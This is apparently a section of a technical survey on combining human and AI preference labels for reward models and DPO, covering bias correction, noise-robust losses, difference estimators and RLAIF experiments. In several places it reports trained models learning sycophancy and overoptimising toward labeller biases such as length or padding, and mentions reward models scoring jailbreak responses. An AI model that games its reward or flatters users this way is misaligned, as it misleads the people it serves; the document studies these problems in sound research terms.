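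*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when labellers have different preferences, a reward model trained on unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset. If the labellers' deviations from the average score are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the ranking matches the one by average score. A bias towards length breaks that condition, because its effect differs between long and short responses.

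Pooled labels also hide how strongly each labeller prefers a response. Two labellers who each choose the first response 75% of the time produce the same totals as one who always chooses it and one who chooses at random. The average score gap between the responses is 1.1 in the first case and can be arbitrarily large in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward of even two Bradley-Terry annotators from pooled comparisons, however many there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a similar result, that pairwise labels alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator. *PEBS* (2026) notes that naive pooling fits an average rater who may not match any actual person. Developers who record whether each label came from a human or an AI can still compare the two labellers directly.

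Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling with Anthropic's public preference data, in which annotators judged about half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They compared how reward models scored safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. They also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced this model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. People supplied both sets of labels, so this is evidence about mixing standards of judgment rather than about AI labellers. But a recipe that uses human labels for helpfulness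 and AI labels for harmlessness mixes standards in the same way.

The reward model also generalises between pairs. Liu and colleagues explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, training is logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses in each pair. A label on one pair therefore changes the scores of every response that shares those features. In a synthetic test, *ABC-Align* (2026), a method for correcting a biased AI labeller, represents the bias as a shift in these feature weights.

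Generalisation can undo the benefit of placing human labels on the biased pairs. Suppose the reward model can't distinguish padded responses from other long ones, and both labellers choose the longer response 90% of the time in the rest of the data. Even with all the human labels on the biased pairs, the model learns a single probability of preferring the longer response, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.48 ≈ 0.86. Random placement gave the same figure when the model could tell the two kinds of response apart. If the model does recognise padding, generalisation can help, because a few human labels can correct its predictions on many pairs that no person has seen.

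Finally, a labeller's errors depend on the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies labellers who favour answers that agree with the user's false belief. It shows that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrective ones exactly when the average log-odds of the labels favour agreement. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less on average. For example, if ten pairs are equally common and the agreeing answer wins 60% of the labels on nine of them but 1% on the tenth, the average log-odds slightly favour the correction, so it earns the higher average reward.

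When Bradley-Terry doesn't fit, the result still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the model's error. For probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and an average error of 0.02, average log-odds above 0.22 are sufficient. Shapira and colleagues also point out that this bias follows the user's beliefs, so it can favour opposite answers on different prompts. Balancing a dataset between two sides of a debate therefore won't remove it.

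### Losses that correct for label noise

If the errors are random and their rate is known, a developer can correct the loss instead of buying better labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss on each label with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

With a reward gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. At a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of the labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 ≈ 0.31, the loss that clean labels would give. In the earlier example, training on this loss recovers 0.80 from labels that show 0.68.

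Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model's predictions less confident but moves the target further from the truth, from 0.68 to about 0.61.

Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that the correction needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as clean data would, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. They tested the method by training a model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. DPO with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and DPO with smoothing 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model, the correction reached 0.94, smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. The experiment suited the method because the flips were random and the researchers had set the rate themselves.

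The same correction makes a systematic bias worse, because it moves every probability away from 0.5, including the wrong ones. If a developer assumes a 5% error rate throughout the data, the correction raises the AI labeller's probability of preferring the padded responses from 0.90 to 0.94, and the reward gap in their favour grows from 2.20 to 2.83.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. A second model estimates the rate from features such as the responses' lengths, and training alternates between this model and the policy. They prove that with the correct flip rates, the loss has the same minimum as on clean labels. On a public dataset with 40% simulated flips that depended on the content, a small model trained this way ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for Chowdhury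 and colleagues' uniform correction.

The simulated errors were probably easier to learn than real ones, since a simple rule based on features of the pairs decided which labels to flip. The method's accuracy was higher with 40% flips than with 10%. The features also have the same values whichever response wins, so the flip model can learn that errors are common when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they favour the longer response.

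Some biases can't be modelled as flipped human labels, because the AI labeller's preference is both different from people's and stronger. If people choose the padded response 30% of the time, flipping every one of their labels raises that to only 70%, so no flip rate can reproduce an AI labeller that chooses it 90% of the time.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, avoid estimating flip rates. They split the expected training loss for each input into a clean part and an erroneous part, weighted by the chance of error on that input. Their method then leaves out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. This should work well against scattered mistakes. But when an AI labeller makes the same mistake on a group of similar pairs, the filter could remove the few correct human labels because they conflict with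 the rest.

The same problem affects estimates of label noise. Using software that flags suspicious labels, Pan and colleagues estimated 6.1% noise in UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and 39.0% in Anthropic's human-labelled data. Such software flags few of the errors caused by a consistent bias, so the lower estimate doesn't show that the AI labels are closer to what people want. To detect a consistent bias, developers need trusted labels on some of the pairs where it occurs.

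## Using a small human sample to correct AI labels

If people label a random sample of pairs that the AI labeller has also judged, a developer can measure how far the two differ on average and subtract the difference. The method is easiest to follow with a single number. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. The AI labeller judges 10,000 pairs and picks the longer response in 60% of them. People and the AI labeller both judge another 500 pairs from the same source, where the AI picks the longer response 61% of the time and people pick it 51% of the time. The AI labeller overstates the figure by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 50%:

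estimate = average AI label on the large set − average of (AI label − human label) on the small set

Survey statisticians have used this "difference estimator" since the 1970s, and machine learning researchers have called it prediction-powered inference since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two are algebraically the same when estimating an average. The estimate is right on average however bad the AI labeller is, as long as the small human-labelled set is a random sample of the same kind of pairs.

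A bad labeller makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the AI and the person agree on 80% of pairs, the AI alone picks the longer response on 15%, and the person alone picks it on 5%. If a label is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one, the AI label minus the human label has a mean of 0.1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this difference as the disagreement rate minus the square of the mean discrepancy, which is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.25 when people are evenly split, so 100 human labels with the correction are about as precise as 132 without it. With 500 human labels, adding 10,000 AI labels only reduces the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 2.0.

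For a given rate of disagreement, a consistent bias does less harm to this correction than scattered errors do. The variance would be 0.16 if all the disagreements favoured the longer response, and 0.20 if they were split evenly between the longer and shorter ones. Consistent bias does more harm than scattered errors to the noise-corrected losses in the last section.

At 75% agreement with no average bias, the variance is 0.25, the same as with human labels alone, so the AI labels add nothing. At 60% it is 0.40, and the developer would do better without the AI labels. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate fixes this. When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight on the corrected estimate is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). In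 the example this is 0.15 / 0.24, or about 0.63. The variance then falls to 0.16, which makes the estimate from 100 human labels as precise as one from 160 human labels alone. With the best weight, the estimate is never noisier than the human-only estimate.

### From an average to a training loss

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), survey statisticians mostly applied these estimators to averages and totals, while most recent work deals with parameters that minimise a loss. A reward model's training loss is an average over pairs, so the same subtraction works on it.

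*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this for DPO and calls the result debiased DPO, or DB-DPO. The AI labeller first judges the human-labelled pairs as well as its own. Training then minimises

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average over the human-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

where w is a weight that equals 1 when both sets of pairs come from the same source.

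The correction is zero for pairs on which the two labellers agree. Where they disagree, let g be the reward for the AI's choice minus the reward for the person's choice. The loss is −log σ(g) under the AI's label and −log σ(−g) under the person's, so the correction adds the difference, g, to the loss for that pair. Training can then reduce the loss by raising the score of the person's choice relative to the AI's.

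For a group of similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the AI labeller's rate minus the measured discrepancy. For the padded responses from the last section, this corrected target is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, the rate at which people choose them. The target stays the same whatever share of the pairs humans label. Plain mixing, with human labels on a random 7% of pairs, gave a target of 0.86. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that 7% includes about 700 padded pairs, enough to measure the discrepancy to within about 2 percentage points.

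The correction can fail badly when a group has very few human labels. Suppose only three of the padded pairs have a human label, and the two labellers choose independently within the group. In about a quarter of such samples, the AI picks the padded response and the person rejects it on all three pairs. The measured discrepancy is then 1, and the target is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. No probability can be negative, so no finite reward gap minimises the loss, and training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores further apart. A flexible enough model can treat every pair as its own group. The theory behind DB-DPO rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded, but a developer would have to enforce that bound in practice, for instance by stopping training early.

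### When the human-labelled pairs are different

Human labels often come from an older dataset, with responses by other models. The AI labeller's errors on those responses may not match its errors on the new ones. DB-DPO therefore weights each human-labelled pair by how much likelier its responses are under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs:

w = [P_AI(y₁) / P_Hum(y₁)] × [P_AI(y₂) / P_Hum(y₂)]

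Here P_AI and P_Hum are the probabilities that the two sources give each response. If bulleted answers are twice as common in the new data, a pair of bulleted answers gets a weight of 4.

Developers rarely know these probabilities, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and used its output to estimate the ratio. They split the prompts in half and weighted each half with a classifier trained on the other. They then clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so the bulleted pair would get a weight of 1.25 instead of 4. In their summarisation test, the estimated weights raised the corrected model's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Because the weights were clipped so tightly, the test can't show how well reweighting works when the two sources differ a lot.

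Placement creates the same problem. If a developer puts every human label on the suspicious 10% of pairs and leaves w at 1, the correction averages over those pairs alone and gives them ten times the weight they should have. Weighting each human label by the inverse of its pair's chance of being selected for human labeling fixes this, but only if every pair had some chance. Otherwise, the correction omits any differences between human and AI labels on the excluded pairs.

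The paper also bounds how much average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy that DPO could have found with unlimited human labels. Up to a constant, the bound is

1/(βε) × [ (v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + ν^(1/2) × error in the weights ]

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which the two labellers disagree. β is DPO's penalty weight, and ε is a lower limit on the probability that the reference policy gives any response.

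The human labels enter only through ν/n, so the number needed to keep that term constant grows in proportion to the disagreement rate. A labeller that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs needs a third as many human labels as one that disagrees on 30%. Under further assumptions, the fourth roots become square roots, and halving the error takes four times as many labels instead of sixteen. More labels don't shrink the last term, which disappears if the developer knows the true weights.

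The bound is useful for these proportions but not for actual numbers, because a 100-word response can easily have a probability below one in a billion billion, which makes 1/ε enormous. The disagreement rate also cannot fall to zero, since no AI labeller can match every human label when people disagree with one another.

### Tests of DB-DPO

The experiments covered film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue. Each AI labeller had a deliberate bias built in, so that the researchers could control the bias. For summaries, the labeller chose the longer one if the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words, and otherwise used the choice of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The other labellers favoured either the first response listed or text to which the labeller itself assigned a high probability. Agreement with the trusted labels was only 63% to 67%.

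A sentiment classifier supplied the trusted labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, supplied them for summaries and dialogue. None of these labels was a new human judgment, so the experiments test whether one model's labels can correct another's. Real human labels would probably make the correction noisier, because Haiku is probably more consistent than a group of annotators.

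For summarisation, the researchers varied the trusted share of a fixed pool of 14,764 prompts. They measured how often each policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries, first with Haiku as judge and then with GPT-6 Luna, which had played no part in the training:

| Win rate, % | 5% trusted | 10% | 20% | 30% | All trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku as judge, plain mixing | 67.1 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 81.6 |
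| Haiku as judge, DB-DPO | 69.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna as judge, plain mixing | 69.5 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna as judge, DB-DPO | 69.9 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 77.2 |

With Haiku as the judge, correction with 10% trusted labels did slightly better than plain mixing with 30%, but it closed only about 40% of the gap to a model trained entirely on trusted labels. The gains are smaller under the second judge, at most 2.2 points, and there is almost no gain with 5% trusted labels. Part of the improvement measured by Haiku may therefore be a closer fit to Haiku's own preferences. The margins of error are about ±1.1 points, but they don't include variation between training runs because each entry comes from a single run.

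At 20% trusted labels, DB-DPO also beat plain mixing on the other tasks. Its win rate rose from 83.1% to 86.8% on film reviews. On dialogue, it rose from 57.0% to 59.7% with Haiku as judge and from 53.8% to 55.4% with GPT-6 Luna, where the margins of error are nearly 2 points.

The experiments show that correcting is better than mixing, but they leave out training on the trusted labels alone, so the AI labels might not have helped at all. The variance formula gives reason to doubt that AI labels with 63% agreement were useful. Even if all the errors had favoured the longer summary, the variance for an average would be 0.37 − 0.37² ≈ 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 of human labels alone. DB-DPO also applies the full correction, without the tuned weight that protects against a poor labeller.

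### Correcting the labels as the policy changes

The same paper's second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry model and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference model's. During training, the policy generates new responses and the AI labeller compares them with the reference model's. DIPO then subtracts the labeller's bias, which it measures on the human-labelled pairs after reweighting them to resemble the policy's current responses.

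This matters for overoptimisation because training can push the policy towards responses that the AI labeller overrates. The human-labelled pairs stay fixed, so as the policy moves away from them, a few pairs get most of the weight and the estimate of the bias becomes noisier. Clipping limits this noise but leaves some of the bias in place. When the clipping range widened from 0.8–1.25 to 0.7–1.43, DIPO's win rate on summaries fell by about 1 point with Haiku as judge and 1.6 points with GPT-6 Luna.

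DIPO's results are mixed. At a 20% trusted share, its win rate on summaries was 69.8% with Haiku as judge, against 65.6% for the uncorrected version. With GPT-6 Luna as judge, it scored slightly below the uncorrected version at a 20% share (67.0% against 67.7%) and 5 points below it at 30%. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a term computed from the trusted labels alone, reached 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with GPT-6 Luna at a 20% share. The extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the gain can't all be attributed to better use of the labels.

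DIPO's strongest theoretical result is about evaluating a fixed policy. In large samples, a version of its estimator is as precise as any regular estimator can be, provided that AI labels far outnumber human ones and the AI labeller's probabilities converge to people's. The researchers state that this result doesn't extend to learning a policy.

### The same correction for image models

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same loss to image generators, with real human labels. Its main experiments used 1,250 image pairs labeled by people and 3,750 labeled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. Qwen2.5-VL tended to favor coherent style, while people cared more about photographic realism.

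They show that the correction amounts to changing the labels. Write 1 if a labeller picks the first image and 0 if it picks the second. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label, and a pair with one gets the target

AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the AI picks the first image and the person picks the second, the target is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in its target, targets outside the range 0 to 1 still give the right answer on average. They also show how strongly each disagreement affects training. Pham and colleagues filled half of every training batch with human-labelled pairs, which lowers the multiplier to 2 but uses those pairs more often in training.

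Their experiments include the comparison that the DB-DPO tests lack. PickScore is an automatic measure trained on people's choices between images. With the Stable Diffusion 1.5 generator and pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, the scores were:

| Training labels | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 |
| The same labels, corrected | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

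Adding AI labels without a correction slightly lowered the score, but adding them with one raised it to the level reached with 5,000 human labels. The researchers had also used PickScore to choose the 5,000 pairs, which could have inflated the result, but the advantage over plain mixing persisted on a random subset. The gain was much smaller on a second dataset, where Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 93% of pairs instead of 83% and there was less bias to remove.

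About 20 people then compared roughly 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to the mixed one 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. The difference in how well the images followed the prompt was too small to be sure of. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one by 54.0% to 46.0% overall. They didn't compare the corrected model with the one trained on 1,250 human labels, so the only evidence that the AI labels added anything comes from the automatic scores.

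When Pham and colleagues flipped labels at random until only half were right, correction still beat mixing, 21.65 to 21.56, but both scores were below the 21.76 reached with human labels alone. As with an average, the full correction can be worse than using no AI labels. A labeller built on CLIP, an older image-text model, also agreed with people only half the time, yet its corrected result was close to the result with Qwen2.5-VL. The CLIP labeller's errors were presumably more consistent than random flips, and so easier to correct.

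The correction also depends on keeping the human labels separate from the AI labeller. When the model being trained had already learned from the human labels and then supplied the AI labels, correction raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. A labeller fitted to the human labels will agree with them even if it is wrong on other examples, so the measured discrepancy shrinks towards zero. The same would happen if a developer tuned an AI labeller's prompt on the human sample and then used that sample to measure the labeller's bias.

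Pham and colleagues prove that, with randomly placed human labels, the squared error of the learned reward gaps falls in inverse proportion to the total number of labels, even if the AI labeller's bias persists. The result assumes that the human share of labels stays fixed, and the constant in the error bound grows roughly with the inverse square of that share. Adding more AI labels to the same 1,250 human ones therefore doesn't tighten the bound.

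### Paying for two grades of human judgment

Human judgments vary in price, so a developer may have to choose between a few careful ones and many quick ones. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a version of this choice in *Labels or Preferences?*. Two AI models each guess an answer. The developer can pay one unit of money for a person to say which guess is closer to the truth, or ρ units for the true answer. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, uses a small initial sample to estimate how informative each kind of label is, then chooses the mix that gives the most precise final estimate for the budget.

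Some true answers turn out to be indispensable. If they contain any relevant information that the comparisons lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as their share approaches zero. Cheap comparisons are worth buying when

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ measure how much of the relevant variation a developer can explain with the true answer, with the comparison and with the AI guesses alone. If these are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so comparisons belong in the mix once a true answer costs more than three times as much.

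Dong and colleagues tried the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, estimating how politeness relates to hedges such as "maybe". For the same budget, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true ratings, and choosing which label to buy based on each request's features narrowed them further. However, the researchers computed which AI guess was closer to the human rating instead of asking anyone, so the comparisons contained none of the mistakes that people make.

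The method estimates a statistical quantity rather than training a reward model. For preference labels, the closest thing to a true answer would be a careful expert judgment, and the cheap label would be a crowdworker's quick choice. The formula is designed to make the estimate precise, which is different from choosing labels for their effect on the finished policy.

### How many human labels a judge can save

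Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on such corrections when the goal is to estimate a model's average score. AI verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the true ones. The limit holds for every unbiased method that treats the verdicts as black boxes and draws its human sample at random, no matter how many AI verdicts are available.

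High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge ignores the answers and approves 90% of them at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no average bias, but its labels are uncorrelated with the truth, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Their main theorem shows that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge at most doubles the value of each human label. The model then fails no more often than the judge makes mistakes, so a failing verdict is weak evidence of a real failure. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, and a judge that makes half as many can at most quadruple the value of each human label. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limits apply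 to crowdworkers standing in for experts.

In their tests, the savings in human labels were usually less than a factor of two. GPT-4 never reached that factor as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded it only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. Sampling each type of question separately can also avoid the theorem's condition, but it rarely saved more than a factor of two over ordinary stratified sampling.

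The factor-of-two theorem doesn't apply to training on preference labels, because its condition compares the judge's accuracy with the score of the model being evaluated, and a training set has no such score. The closest equivalent is how often the first response wins. If the order is random, that is 50%, so only a judge no better than chance would meet the condition.

The more general limit, 1 / (1 − ρ²), still applies to any average that a developer estimates from the labels. With random order and equally common errors in both directions, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one:

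| Agreement with individual human labels | Most that AI labels can multiply human ones |
|---|---|
| 63% | 1.07 |
| 71% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 83% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.8 |

To cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, an AI labeller must agree with individual human labels about 85% of the time. When two people agree only 71% of the time, even an AI labeller that always picked the consensus would match individual labels only about 83% of the time, so noise in the human labels keeps the reduction below half in practice.

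In training, AI labels could save less than this or more. An AI labeller's only inputs are the prompt and the two responses, which the reward model also receives. With enough human labels, a flexible reward model could therefore learn to predict people's choices as well as the labeller does, and the AI labels would save nothing. When human labels are few, the AI labels can help the reward model learn features that the human sample is too small to cover, such as what a correct proof looks like. No theorem here limits that benefit.

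The experiments are consistent with this looser account. On PickScore, Pham and colleagues' 1,250 corrected human labels matched 5,000 uncorrected ones, a fourfold reduction, although people still slightly preferred the model that used 5,000. In the summarisation test, 30% trusted labels with correction fell well short of 100%, so correction reduced the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of less than 3.3.

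## Experiments that change the share of human labels

The simplest way to test what human labels contribute is to train one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which policy's responses they prefer. Lee and colleagues at Google did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless answers. They used public, human-labelled datasets with about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of responses for each kind of dialogue. For the AI version, a large language model, PaLM 2 L, labelled the same pairs. The reward models and policies all started from versions of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model.

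| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward model accuracy, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy result, human labels | 73% wins | 64% wins | 76% harmless |
| Policy result, AI labels | 71% wins | 63% wins | 88% harmless |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Wins are against a baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning. When compared directly with the human-label policy, the AI-label policy won 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, so raters had no clear preference.

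The only clear difference was in harmlessness, where AI labels did better. But raters marked each response as harmless or harmful without judging whether it was useful, so a policy that refused more often would also have scored higher.

Both versions used a mix of human and AI judgments. Lee's team chose the AI labeller's prompt for each task by checking it against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels. They also used a language model's judgments, along with their own inspection, to pick the final version of every policy, including the ones with human labels. The AI labels were soft and the human labels were hard, so the two versions differed in label format as well as labeller.

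### Why the less accurate reward models did as well

On helpful dialogue, the AI-label reward model was 8.2 points less accurate than the human-label one, but the policy trained with it was about as good. Random noise in the held-out labels can't explain the accuracy gap, because such noise shrinks the measured gap.

Part of the explanation may be that the held-out labels came from the same annotation projects as the human training labels. A reward model can score higher on the accuracy test by learning the tastes of one group of annotators, but this advantage disappears when different people judge the policy.

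*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results that fit this explanation. It compares reward models trained separately on several dozen public preference datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site had the highest score, 69.4, on a test made from votes on that site, but it averaged only 61.7 over seven benchmarks. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, scored 64.4 on the same test and averaged 68.8 over the benchmarks. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and responses, so the labeller isn't responsible for the whole difference.

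Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight and is measured on old responses, but the policy writes new ones, and only some of the reward model's mistakes affect what the policy learns to write. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from a short labelling prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The first model was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but raters preferred the policy trained with the second 59% of the time. This result comes from only one pair of policies, and the figure falls to 55% after a correction for length.

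Larger differences in accuracy do seem to matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained policies against four reward models whose benchmark averages ranged from about 69 to 86. Better reward models produced better policies for both base models tested. But AI judges scored those policies, so this is weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

A labeller's agreement with people can also be a misleading guide to how well the policy performs. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries, its choices matched people's only 62.7% of the time, and the reward model trained on its labels was 66.4% accurate. The policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% when PaLM 2 L did the labelling.

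Position bias may explain some of this. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in 56% of pairs even after the responses were swapped, nearly always the second position. PaLM 2 L did so in 18% of pairs, usually choosing the first. Suppose PaLM 2 XS gives a summary a preference probability of 0.15 when it comes first and 0.90 when it comes second. The average is 0.525, which trains the reward model toward a score gap of only 0.1. The agreement figure counts this label as a full preference for the summary, so it is a complete error if people prefer the other one, but the label has almost no effect in training. Averaging the two orders therefore turns much of the position bias into weak labels rather than wrong ones.

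The human evaluation could also have missed real differences. It covered about 2,000 sets of responses across all the comparisons, and even 1,000 comparisons between two policies leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The detailed-prompt recipe beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main test and 67% in the test of prompts, so a difference of a few points may not be meaningful.

### An easy baseline

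The summarisation baseline was trained to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Raters preferred the AI-label policy to those original summaries 79% of the time, and the human-label policy 80% of the time. This left a lot of room for improvement, and writing longer summaries was an easy way to achieve some of it. Both policies' summaries averaged a little over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that with summaries of equal length, the win rates fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, which removed more than half of each policy's lead over an even split.

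If human and AI labels both reward longer summaries, both policies will beat a baseline that writes short ones. The comparison then provides little information about cases where the labellers disagree.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect of the baseline in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They first trained models to imitate GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of their prompts, then used DPO with GPT-4's preference labels on the rest. For nearly every base model, the labels raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But imitating GPT-4's answers on all the prompts, with no preference labels, worked as well or better. When the first stage used GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-3.5's, GPT-4's labels added little or nothing. GPT-4 also judged the results, which should have favoured its labels.

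They also ran a simulation with 100 possible responses, in which the labels came from the true reward. The policy started with responses around the 40th percentile and improved. It still did worse than a policy that imitated a teacher around the 80th percentile, because the pairs contained too few good responses to learn from. More human labels wouldn't have helped, since the labels already came from the true reward.

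Sharma and colleagues didn't test a version with human labels, so their results can't show what share of labels should be human. The results do show that a large gain after training on AI labels can come from a weak starting point, so the gain alone isn't evidence that the AI labels are as good as human ones.

### Adding AI labels to human ones

Lee and colleagues also added PaLM 2 L's labels to the human labels for summaries and trained a new reward model on both. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. When the two policies were compared directly, the combined version won 48% of the time. Neither difference is significant.

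Pham and colleagues got a similar result with images. Adding uncorrected AI labels to 1,250 human ones slightly lowered the score. In the summary experiment, the human dataset was already large, so extra labels had less to add. The number of AI labels in that experiment wasn't reported, so the human share is unknown. The total number of labels changed along with the share, and its researchers didn't try correcting the AI labels. They suggest that it might work better to add far more AI labels than human ones, or to train on AI labels first and then collect human labels on the new policy's responses.

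### More wins, fewer satisfactory answers

All of these results depend on which response people prefer, but people can prefer a response that isn't good enough to use. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent trained a 13-billion-parameter model with labels from GPT-3.5. About 20 evaluators then reviewed its answers to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written them. They judged whether each answer was better than the starting model's and whether it was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

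| Policy | Wins against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
| AI labels, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| AI labels, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| AI labels, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Improved AI labels, middle | 56.9% | 65.0% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new answers more often but found fewer of them satisfactory. Li and colleagues examined individual cases and found that most of the wins came from better style in answers that were already fine. For example, when asked the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the starting model correctly answered $28.75. The trained model gave the same figure and won because it also showed how to work out the tip. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained model gave the line and then added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

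The drop in satisfactory answers is only 11 out of 240, which could be due to chance. But the rate kept falling as training continued, and the model's average on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. The reward continued to rise, so this looks like overoptimisation.

GPT-3.5's labels matched human judgments on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. The improved version therefore used a different procedure for mathematics and multiple choice. The labeller first compared each response's final answer with a standard answer and preferred correct responses to wrong ones. It judged the reasoning only when both answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice.

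The H in HRLAIF stands for "hybrid", which refers to labelling in several stages for different kinds of prompt. An AI made the preference labels in both versions, though people supplied the standard answers. The experiment had no human-label version, so it can't show whether human labels would have prevented the decline. Annotators who like detailed answers might also have caused some of the decline.

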